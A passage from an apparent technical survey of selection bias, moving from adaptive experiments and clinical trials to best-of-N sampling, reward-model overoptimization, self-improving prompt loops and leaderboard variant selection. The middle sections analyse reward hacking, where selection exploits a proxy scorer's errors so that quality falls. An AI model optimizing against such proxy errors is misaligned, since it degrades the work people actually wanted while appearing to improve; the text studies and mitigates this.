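Inverse-probability weighting, which the refugee-matching studies also used, divides each result by the probability that the algorithm would draw that arm in that round, given everything before it. Rounds in which the arm isn't drawn count as zero, and the estimate is the average over all rounds. If the probability is p, the result enters with probability p and is multiplied by 1/p. These factors cancel, so each round's expected contribution is the arm's true mean, whatever happened earlier. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*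 (2026) uses the same cancellation for algorithms that take each user's characteristics into account.

The drawback is high variance. In the example, a second toss after a 0 is rare, so a 1 on that toss counts as 10. The estimate is then (0 + 10)/2 = 5, for a coin that can't score more than 1. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025), which deals with trials that randomize each participant many times, limits extreme weights to reduce the variance, but this adds a small bias.

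The method also can't be used with greedy or UCB, because these algorithms draw each arm with a probability of either 0 or 1, which leaves no useful probabilities to weight by. For UCB, Wang and colleagues suggest estimating the bias with their formula and subtracting it.

In 2021, Hadad and others proposed adaptive weights, which count a round less if the algorithm was unlikely to draw the arm in that round. The version in the table multiplies each round's inverse-probability term by √p and divides the total by the sum of these factors. This reduces the variance, but some bias returns because the factors depend on earlier results. If the first toss gives a 0, the second toss gets a small factor, so the 0 gets a larger share of the total weight.

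*Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) shows that adaptive weights can also fail when outcomes change over time. In its simulation, the first 50 of 200 people had an equal chance of getting either arm. Each later person had a 0.8 probability of getting the arm with the higher mean so far. Outcomes improved over time, and the second arm was usually ahead, so adaptive weights gave more weight to later, better outcomes for the second arm and to earlier, worse ones for the first. As a result, they overestimated the second arm and underestimated the first, while ordinary inverse-probability weights showed no visible bias.

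Suppose outcomes in both arms are one unit higher for the last 150 people, and the second arm leads throughout that period. By a rough calculation, weighting by √p would then exaggerate the second arm's advantage by about 0.14 units.

Nie and colleagues compared three of these remedies in simulations. Fresh data raised the mean squared error by 1% to 35% across greedy, ε-greedy and lil' UCB, because they kept the total number of draws fixed, which left only half for estimation. Inverse-probability weighting, which they could use only with ε-greedy, multiplied the error by 2.4 to 4. Conditional likelihood left 2% to 18% of the bias and reduced the mean squared error in every case, by up to 60%.

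That last result partly reflects a change in the data. To make the calculation work, Nie and colleagues added random noise to the scores the algorithm used to pick arms. With that much noise, greedy would draw the leading arm only 56% of the time when its lead is 0.25. In a test with two arms and 1,000 rounds, conditional likelihood lowered greedy's mean squared error from 0.255 to about 0.001. Such accuracy requires hundreds of draws of each arm, but ordinary greedy often stops drawing an arm after a few. The added noise must therefore account for much of the improvement, and it also makes greedy draw the worse arm far more often.

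An unbiased estimate doesn't guarantee a valid confidence interval either. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* requires the inverse probabilities to stabilize as the experiment continues, because otherwise the variance of the estimate can depend on chance results early on. *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) provides variance estimates for designs that do stabilize, and these tend to be too large rather than too small.

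### Clinical trials that drop treatments

Some clinical trials compare several treatments with one control group and continue recruiting only for the treatment that looks best at an interim analysis. Brückner, Titman and Jaki (2017) studied such trials when the outcome is the time until an event, such as death, in *Estimation in multi-arm two-stage trials with treatment selection and time-to-event endpoint*. At the interim analysis, the estimated effect is on average too high for the chosen treatment and too low for the dropped treatments.

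The two biases are linked, because a treatment's errors when it wins and when it loses must cancel on average. If a treatment wins with probability P, then

bias when dropped = −bias when chosen × P/(1 − P).

Suppose three treatments are equally good and all four groups, including the control, are the same size. Sharing the control gives the estimates a correlation of about 0.5, so the chosen treatment's estimated effect is too high by 0.60 standard errors on average, as in the earlier example with correlated errors. Each treatment is chosen a third of the time, and its errors average to zero over all trials, so when it is dropped, its estimated effect is too low by 0.30 standard errors on average. Someone who later combines the results of many trials would underestimate treatments that had been unlucky at the interim analysis.

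Unlike a bandit algorithm that abandons an arm, researchers can keep collecting data on a treatment dropped from a trial by following the patients already taking it. Brückner and colleagues show that both biases shrink roughly in proportion to the number of events at the interim analysis divided by the number at the end, so if the number of events doubles between the two, the biases are about halved. The new events can come from patients who joined before or after the interim analysis, with the same effect.

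They also used simulations to test several corrections for the chosen treatment. All tended to overcorrect, and only the shrinkage methods reduced the mean squared error.

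## Best-of-N: when a learned scorer picks among sampled outputs, from 2020

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a developer can sample N answers and keep the best. People seldom have time to judge them all, so in best-of-N sampling a second model, the scorer, rates them and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The scorer is often a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. It can also estimate whether an answer to a maths or coding problem is correct, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) explains. Stiennon and others used best-of-N for summaries in 2020, and Meta later fine-tuned Llama 2 on outputs selected this way.

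### Quality plus error

Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 independent standard normal draws averages 1.77, so with N = 16 the winning score averages √2 × 1.77 = 2.50. Half the variance of the scores comes from quality, so the winner's true quality averages half that, or 1.25.

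A perfect scorer would pick an output worth 1.77 on average. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that no selection rule can beat this average when true quality is normally distributed. The optimizer's curse of 1.25 therefore consists of 0.73 of maximization bias and 0.52 of regret. A developer using the noisy scorer would need almost 100 samples to match the quality of a perfect scorer's pick from 16.

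In the last column below, the error comes from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same standard deviation of 1 as the normal error. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal, so extreme values are much more common.

| N | True quality, perfect scorer | True quality, normal error | True quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
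| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.28 |

More samples always help when the scorer's error is normally distributed. When the error is heavy-tailed, the selected output's true quality peaks at about 1.3 when N is between 40 and 50, then falls back towards 0, the quality of an average output. This happens because a very high score requires exceptional quality or an exceptional error. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the winner of a large sample is usually an ordinary output with a huge error.

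Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this for outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of these outputs approaches the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. The paper did not study best-of-N, but the result carries over because, given the runner-up's score, the winner is an output that scores above it, and the runner-up's score rises as N grows.

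Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave text written by a Llama model scores that looked roughly normally distributed. For random strings of tokens, the evidence was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they think errors in practice probably depend on quality, in which case light tails don't guarantee a good result.

### Why scoring again doesn't help

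A reward model, like the neural networks that score positions in tree search, normally gives an output the same score every time, so averaging repeated scores leaves the error unchanged. The error is a fixed function of the output and looks random only because the outputs are sampled randomly.

A scorer also makes similar errors on similar outputs. If it overrates long answers and all 16 samples are equally long, the error raises every score by the same amount and doesn't affect the choice, as with the oil-field plans earlier. If their lengths differ, the scorer will favour the long ones, and sampling more outputs will turn up even longer ones.

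Like the fitted models that Bastani and colleagues studied, a scorer can be accurate on typical outputs and still be badly wrong about the winner. Suppose a scorer overrates one output in a hundred by 1 point, scores the rest exactly, and picks an overrated output whenever one appears. On average, a single sample is overrated by 0.01 points, the winner of 16 samples by 0.15, and the winner of 100 samples by 0.63.

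This growth has a general limit. Best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as it was before, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the winner's error is at most √N times the scorer's root mean squared error on ordinary outputs. In the example, the root mean squared error is 0.1, so the limit for N = 100 is 1.

### How far selection moves the outputs

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary ones. Each output has a ratio, its probability under best-of-N divided by its original probability, and the divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that best-of-N returns.

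If no two outputs have the same score and each has a negligible probability, an output that scores higher than a share u of all outputs becomes N·u^(N−1) times as likely. The divergence is therefore the average of log N + (N−1)·log u. Under best-of-N, log u averages −1/N, which gives

divergence = log N − (N−1)/N.

This is 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.91 for N = 1,000, so the divergence grows slowly.

Many papers used this formula as an exact result. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. If a model can only answer yes or no, each with probability ½, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. If no output has a probability above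 one in a million, the formula is within 0.02 of the true value for N = 100.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that the selected output scores higher than a fresh one at most N/(N+1) of the time, or 94% for N = 16. In the normal example, the selected output is truly better only about 83% of the time.

### The 2022 experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it, always marking the output with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller scorers, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. Finally, they selected outputs by proxy score and recorded the gold scores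 of those outputs.

Gold scores first rose and then fell, while proxy scores kept rising. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score fitted the curve

gain = d·(α − β·d),

where α and β depend on the scorer. The researchers chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully on samples of up to N = 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The decline is slow because d grows slowly with N. If the peak is at N = 150, the formula implies that 95% of the maximum gain remains at N = 1,000 and 67% at N = 60,000, and that the gain reaches zero only at about 25 million samples.

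Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. When a larger language model wrote the outputs, selection improved them less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning against the same scorers needed far more divergence than best-of-N, so Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare optimization methods.

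Independent normal error can't explain the fall in gold scores, because with such error a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that strong selection finds outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, even though extra length stops helping beyond a certain point.

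The experiment doesn't measure how far the gold model differs from what people want. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture, so they may share errors that human judges would have noticed.

### Coverage and pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how close best-of-N can come to the best possible result. Their answer depends on coverage, which measures how much more often a better policy would produce good outputs than the model does. For example, if 5% of a model's answers are correct, a policy that always gave a correct answer, drawn at random from the model's own correct ones, would make each of these 20 times as likely. The coverage coefficient C is then 20. (A lower coefficient is better.)

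With rewards between 0 and 1, root mean squared scorer error ε, and constants and logarithms left out, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

C/N + √N·ε.

The first term shrinks as the sample becomes more likely to include a good output. The second is the √N limit on the winner's error. The best N balances the two terms and gives a regret of about (C·ε²)^(1/3), while the lowest regret any method can guarantee is about √(C·ε²). With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the two regrets are about 0.13 and 0.04. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the regret of best-of-N does grow like √N.

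Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the lower figure by limiting how much more likely any output can become. It gives each output a weight of

max(score − λ, 0)/β,

where β controls how cautious the selection is, and λ makes the weights average 1. The program estimates λ from a sample, then goes through the outputs and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02. Then λ is 0.8, so only the top 20% of outputs can be selected, and none becomes more than 10 times as likely as before. Additional samples make the selection closer to this rule without making it more extreme.

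In one test, Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, answered school maths problems. With the weakest of four scorers and N = 8,192, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest scorer, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks weren't statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers used its best β but didn't tune N.

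Huang and colleagues suspect that the two methods performed similarly because every answer was either right or wrong. In that case, their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal. Pessimism may help more where quality is a matter of degree.

Whether best-of-N is optimal also depends on how the result is judged. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure how often the selected output beats an alternative, instead of its expected reward. By this standard, a terrible output counts the same as one that loses narrowly. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this measure under mild conditions, although too large an N can still do harm. They also propose a variant that removes this danger.

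### Choosing N

The simplest remedy is to stop sampling before quality falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, developed HedgeTune, which uses a calibration set of outputs with both proxy scores and true ratings. It converts each proxy score to a percentile, u, and looks for the N at which a small further increase would no longer change expected quality. That is where the average of

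true rating × (1 + N·log u) · u^(N−1)

over the model's ordinary outputs is zero. A person or a more expensive model has to supply the true ratings, but only once.

The method relies on a theorem that expected quality has at most one turning point as N grows. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the lowest-scoring 50% of outputs are worth 0, the next 49% are worth 1, the next 0.99% are worth 0 and the top 0.01% are worth 1. Expected quality rises to 0.93 at N = 6, falls to 0.06 at N = 500 and rises again to 0.99 at N = 50,000. The conclusion holds if average quality has at most one turning point as the score rises. A developer can roughly check this condition in the calibration data, though the data may contain few of the highest-scoring outputs.

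Khalaf and colleagues tested their methods on 800 prompts with 12,600 outputs each. They used a reward model trained on human preferences as the gold standard and very small models, with 44 million parameters, as proxies. In some runs, quality peaked and then fell as N grew, and stopping at the right N avoided the loss. In others, the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, and not selecting at all worked best.

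The best N also depends on how much data trained the scorer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model true qualities as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If M comparisons trained the scorer, they covered at most 2M different outputs. Suppose a share p of these could answer the current prompt. By the same argument that limits the maximum of normal errors, the expected gain can't exceed

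σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)),

however many outputs the developer samples. The gain is also at most σ times the square root of twice the divergence. The divergence should therefore grow roughly in line with log(pM), which means that N should grow roughly in proportion to pM. If every comparison is relevant, 500 times as much data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the first limit by only 37%.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 8,192 outputs for each of 128 prompts. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score grew roughly like √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, but for the two larger ones √(log M) fitted significantly better when the training labels contained no noise. The theory assumes that comparing two outputs gives no information about any others, whereas a real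 scorer generalises between similar outputs. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the trend than for a particular choice of N.

### Softer selection, several scorers and shrinkage

A developer can also sample many outputs without always picking the one with the highest score. The table shows the results of three selection rules on a pool of 1,000 outputs, using the two error distributions from the start of this section.

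| Rule | True quality, normal error | True quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score of all 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| Take the highest score among 50 random outputs | 1.59 | 1.33 |
| Take a random output from the top 3% | 1.60 | 1.40 |

When the error is normal, the highest-scoring output is the best choice, so both softer rules give up a lot of quality. They protect against heavy-tailed errors, and choosing from the top 3% does slightly better than choosing from a smaller sample.

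Soft best-of-N, which Khalaf and colleagues also study, picks each output with a probability proportional to e^(λ·score). Selection is random at λ = 0 and comes close to ordinary best-of-N when λ is large. One extreme error can still dominate the weights if they use raw scores, but the theory uses percentiles between 0 and 1, so no output in a large pool becomes more than λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) times as likely to be picked as it would be at random. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of outputs, the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. Their third method, Best-of-Poisson, draws N at random. It closely approximates soft selection from an unlimited pool and has only one setting to tune.

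Averaging several scorers can make the scores more accurate, whereas these rules only limit the damage from a bad scorer. In the normal example with N = 16, averaging four scorers with independent errors raises the chosen output's true quality from 1.25 to 1.58. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the four raise it only to 1.39, and no number of such scorers can raise it above 1.44. Scorers trained on the same data probably share many errors. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which such ensembles reduced overoptimization, though in one of them Eisenstein and others found that the ensembles did not eliminate it. Each extra scorer also adds to the computation needed to rate an output.

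Shrinkage corrects the forecast instead. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies it to a program that repeatedly proposes changes to itself and keeps the best-scoring one (the next section covers repeated selection on one test set). The correction multiplies the winner's lead over the average candidate by a "reliability factor", which is the weight on the estimate in the earlier shrinkage formula. In best-of-N, a developer can estimate this factor by having people rate a random sample of outputs and measuring how much true quality rises with each extra point of score.

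But a reliability factor estimated from ordinary outputs may not hold for extreme ones. In the heavy-tailed example with N = 1,000, the winning score averages about 8.3 and the factor is ½, so shrinkage gives an estimated quality of about 4.2. The actual average is 0.65. Rating a sample of winners would reveal the error if the raters don't share the scorer's mistakes.

### Estimating the whole curve from one pool

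To plot quality against N, a researcher could draw a fresh set of outputs for every N and repeat this many times. It is much cheaper to draw one pool of B outputs and ask what best-of-N would return from a random subset of N of them. Rank the pool from the lowest score to the highest. The output at rank j wins if the subset contains it and N − 1 of the j − 1 outputs below it, which has probability

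(number of ways to choose N−1 from j−1) / (number of ways to choose N from B).

Multiplying each output's true quality by this probability and adding up the results gives an unbiased estimate for any N up to B. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used this estimator, which they credit to Nakano and colleagues' 2021 paper on WebGPT. It doesn't contradict the 1968 impossibility proof, which concerned the largest of several unknown means. The estimator is for the average result of drawing N outputs, and a researcher can repeat that draw using the pool.

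*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the shortcut of drawing the N outputs from the pool with replacement underestimates the expected highest score. The paper is about reporting the best result from N training runs, but the mathematics is the same. With a pool of four scores, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and N = 2, the unbiased estimate is 3.33 and the shortcut gives 3.13. The shortcut can draw the same output twice, so it partly measures best-of-N for a smaller N. It can therefore overestimate true quality once quality has started to fall as N increases.

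An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. When N equals B, there is only one subset, so the estimate for each prompt depends on a single output. The estimates for different N also come from the same pool, so a smooth curve can still be too high or too low across a wide range of N. Resampling the pool doesn't reliably show the uncertainty, because the pool rarely contains the most extreme outputs the model could produce. In simulations with pools of 50, Tang and colleagues found that 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true expected maximum only about 70% of the time at N = 20.

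## Repeated selection on the same test set, from 2010

A developer who keeps the best of several versions usually goes on to improve it. The next candidate then has to beat that version, and the developer often compares the two on the same test items used to choose the earlier winner.

Suppose all versions are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors. A developer who tries 20 changes on the same items, keeping each one that raises the score, ends up with the highest of 21 scores, which is 1.89 standard errors too high on average. Comparing all 21 versions at once would give the same result. Using new items for every comparison wouldn't make the reported progress more accurate, because each comparison would add 0.56 standard errors on average, or 11.3 over 20 comparisons, although nothing had improved. The total is smaller with reused items because any luck in the incumbent's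 score makes it harder for the next candidate to win.

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied the practice of choosing a model's settings by maximizing an estimate of its accuracy. They showed that low variance in this estimate matters at least as much as lack of bias, because random errors can give a worse model the highest score.

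Dwork and co-authors developed Thresholdout, an algorithm for reusing a held-out set safely, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst can access the held-out data only through the algorithm. When the analyst requests a model's accuracy, Thresholdout compares the model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ, it returns the held-out figure with added noise and uses up part of a fixed budget, and it returns no more results once that budget is gone.

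The protection depends on the budget divided by the product of the noise level and the number of items, so for the same budget and protection, a set of 16 items needs 100 times as much noise as a set of 1,600. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) adds that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the held-out set's size.

### Programs that rewrite their own instructions

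Small, reused test sets are common in programs that use a language model to improve their own instructions. In each round, or generation, the model proposes several rewrites, scores them on a selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the incumbent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* models a single such decision as

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error.

All the candidates in a generation face the same incumbent on the same items, so if the incumbent was unlucky there, they all look better than they are. As with the oil-field plans earlier, this shared error doesn't affect the choice, and on new items it averages zero. The overstatement therefore comes from the candidates' own errors. If true gains have a standard deviation of s and own errors one of e, both normal, the best-looking candidate's gain is too high by

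κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

on average, where κ is the expected highest of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is κ·√(s² + e²), and a share e²/(s² + e²) of that lead is error.

With four candidates, κ, the expected largest of four standard normal draws, is 1.03. If the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains (s) and the standard error of each measured gain (e) are both 7 percentage points, as they might be with 16 test items, the test overstates the winner's gain by 5.1 points on average. With 256 items, e falls to 1.75 points and the average overstatement falls to 0.4 points.

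The gains of accepted changes are overstated more when most proposals do harm. Suppose a candidate is worse than the incumbent by one standard deviation of the error in its measured gain. It scores higher than the incumbent only 16% of the time. When it does, it looks 0.53 standard deviations better on average, so its gain is overstated by 1.53 standard deviations.

A program that expects most changes to do harm should therefore ask for more than a positive measured gain. If true gains average μ, the posterior mean of a single candidate's gain is positive only when

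measured gain > −μ · (total error variance) / s².

The same threshold applies to several candidates if their errors are independent. Suppose μ is −9 points and s is 7, close to what the researchers found for later rewrites on one task. Suppose also that the shared error and each candidate's own error each have a standard deviation of 7 points with 16 items. The threshold is then 18 points with 16 items, 4.5 with 64 and 1.1 with 256. Accepting any positive gain, which the paper calls greedy acceptance, is optimal only if μ is zero.

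In trial runs, the researchers also scored every candidate on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current one.

### The pre-registered study

The researchers then wrote down their hypotheses before running a larger study with two Qwen2.5 models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). In each generation, the model was given four mistakes and wrote four rewrites. The table gives averages over eight greedy runs of 20 generations each. The gain is the improvement in accuracy on 600 held-out items, and the excess is the final selection-set score minus held-out accuracy, both in percentage points.

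| Task and model | Gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | Gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the selection set had 16 items, but only 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. This reduction was statistically significant on every dataset except Banking77, where it fell just short of significance. The larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but not to detectably better ones on GSM8K. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy hardly changed.

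The study also tested three stricter acceptance rules. The calibrated rule uses the posterior mean, with a prior from earlier trial runs. Select-then-confirm picks a candidate on half the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The significance test accepts a candidate only if its lead on the shared items is significant at the 5% level. These are the held-out gains with 16 items:

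| Task and model | Greedy | Calibrated rule | Select-then-confirm | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.8 | 6.3 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | 0.5 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | −4.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

None of the alternatives beat greedy acceptance overall. Pooled over the four settings, the calibrated rule ended 2.1 points below it (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below.

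The calibrated rule had looked better on isolated decisions with new items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the calibrated rule raised it by 0.28. This was mainly because the calibrated rule accepted a change in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for the greedy rule.

### A lucky incumbent

This advantage may have disappeared because reusing the items already makes greedy acceptance stricter. If luck raised the incumbent's score by 10 points, a candidate without the same luck has to be truly 10 points better to match it on average. The paper calls this "lock-in". In the second half of the pre-registered greedy runs, the incumbent's score was too high by 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256, after subtracting the starting instruction's own error. These errors are of the same order as the thresholds of 18, 4.5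 and 1.1 in the example above. Greedy acceptance may therefore have applied something like the right threshold by accident, though the comparison is rough because the example describes only one task.

Two other results fit this explanation. With 16 items, changes accepted in the first generation overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, close to the model's prediction of 9.0. Changes accepted later, against an incumbent selected on the same items, overstated theirs by only 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted for new items. In a small trial on TREC with 64 items, drawing new items for every generation raised the number of accepted changes from 16 to 33, but a larger share of them did harm, and the final gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points.

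The researchers don't claim to have shown that lock-in caused these patterns. Later candidates are rewrites of the incumbent, so they may share some of its luck, and the net effect on the comparison is unknown. Good rewrites also become rarer as the instruction improves, which would reduce acceptances even without lock-in. About 14% of late candidates scored up to 1.8 points above the incumbent on the held-out items, but that margin is within one standard error, so these may not be real improvements that the program missed. The trial with new items had only three runs per method, and the runs that used new items produced fewer valid rewrites. A causal test would have to change only the incumbent's luck.

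Two widely used prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2, also overstated their gains. With 16 validation items, GEPA's reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points when the real gain was 19.2, and on Banking77 it was 18.8 when the real gain was 1.2. With 256 items, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points, but the real gains were about the same as with 16. For GEPA on these tasks, then, the small set inflated the estimated gain more than it worsened the choice of prompt. MIPROv2 did choose a better prompt on TREC with more items. Its real gain was 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16.

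A program can check its reported gain by scoring the first and current instructions on 64 items that it has never used for selection. For loops with 16 selection items, this check takes a tenth as many evaluations as the search. It removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still about as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points.

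### Betting on a change

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a stricter acceptance rule that works like a bet. The program starts with a wealth of 1 and compares the candidate with the incumbent item by item. The wealth grows by 50% when only the candidate answers an item correctly and shrinks by 50% when only the incumbent does. The program accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins by the candidate.

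If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair at best, so the average wealth never exceeds 1. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This bound holds no matter when the program stops, so the program can accept a clearly better candidate early and save evaluations.

In the main test, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence, and removing it raised accuracy by 57 points for one small Qwen model and 74 for another. PACE accepted only this real improvement in every run. Greedy acceptance made three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not improve accuracy on 120 held-out items. In a version with no large improvement available, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* reports a similar loss in its exploratory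 runs that did not reappear in its pre-registered runs.

The two studies' findings on strict rules conflict less than they seem to. A strict test easily detects one huge improvement. When ZayxShawn reduced the available gain to 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them and greedy acceptance captured all 18. On TREC, the Qwen2.5 models made much of their progress in several smaller steps, which a strict test with 16 items often misses. The self-improvement study tested PACE only on isolated decisions. With 16 items, PACE avoided the losses that greedy acceptance had on those decisions but gained almost nothing.

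PACE's guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time. A run that tests 100 useless candidates could accept five of them on average without violating the guarantee. If a program first picks the best-looking of four candidates and then tests it on the same items, the chance of accepting a useless one can reach 20%. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't cover a whole run, and relies on the experiments to show that reusing the items does little damage.

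### Reporting a score after the search

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, correct the score that developers report after a prompt search, without changing the search itself. Their method, SIREN, starts with the shortlist of prompts from the search and needs a set of items that the search didn't use. It splits these items in half at random, then uses one half to weight the prompts and the other to measure their weighted average accuracy. It repeats this ten times and averages the results. A bootstrap then gives a confidence interval that allows for noise in both the weights and the measurements.

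The researchers tested SIREN with 11 language models and two search methods on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The highest score on the shortlist averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

But the reference value was the accuracy that SIREN's own weighting rule would achieve, and that rule gives better prompts only slightly more weight. The weights are proportional to e^accuracy, with accuracy between 0 and 1, so two prompts with accuracies of 30% and 40% get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%, and a combined accuracy of 35.25%. A developer who used the better prompt would get 40%. Some of the 1.0 to 3.1 points may therefore be a true difference between the best prompt and a typical one, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes this difference with the overestimate. A more selective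 rule would be closer to what developers do, but it makes intervals less reliable when prompts are nearly tied. In the researchers' simulations, always picking the top prompt lowered the coverage of 95% intervals to 89.8%.

SIREN's guarantee takes the search and its shortlist as given. It doesn't cover how much the result would vary if the developer ran the search again.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

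Selection can also distort comparisons between companies. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores language models using people's votes for the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies tested many private variants there and published only the best. They counted 27 variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

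"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses simulation to estimate the benefit of testing several variants and publishing only the best score. Its summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, but its main text gives about 50 points for 20. Since more variants can't lower the expected maximum, the two figures can't come from the same assumptions. The paper also reports a test in which two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

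LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed, and that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped. LMArena estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that new votes gradually remove this excess. It also argued that a leaderboard should help companies find their best model.

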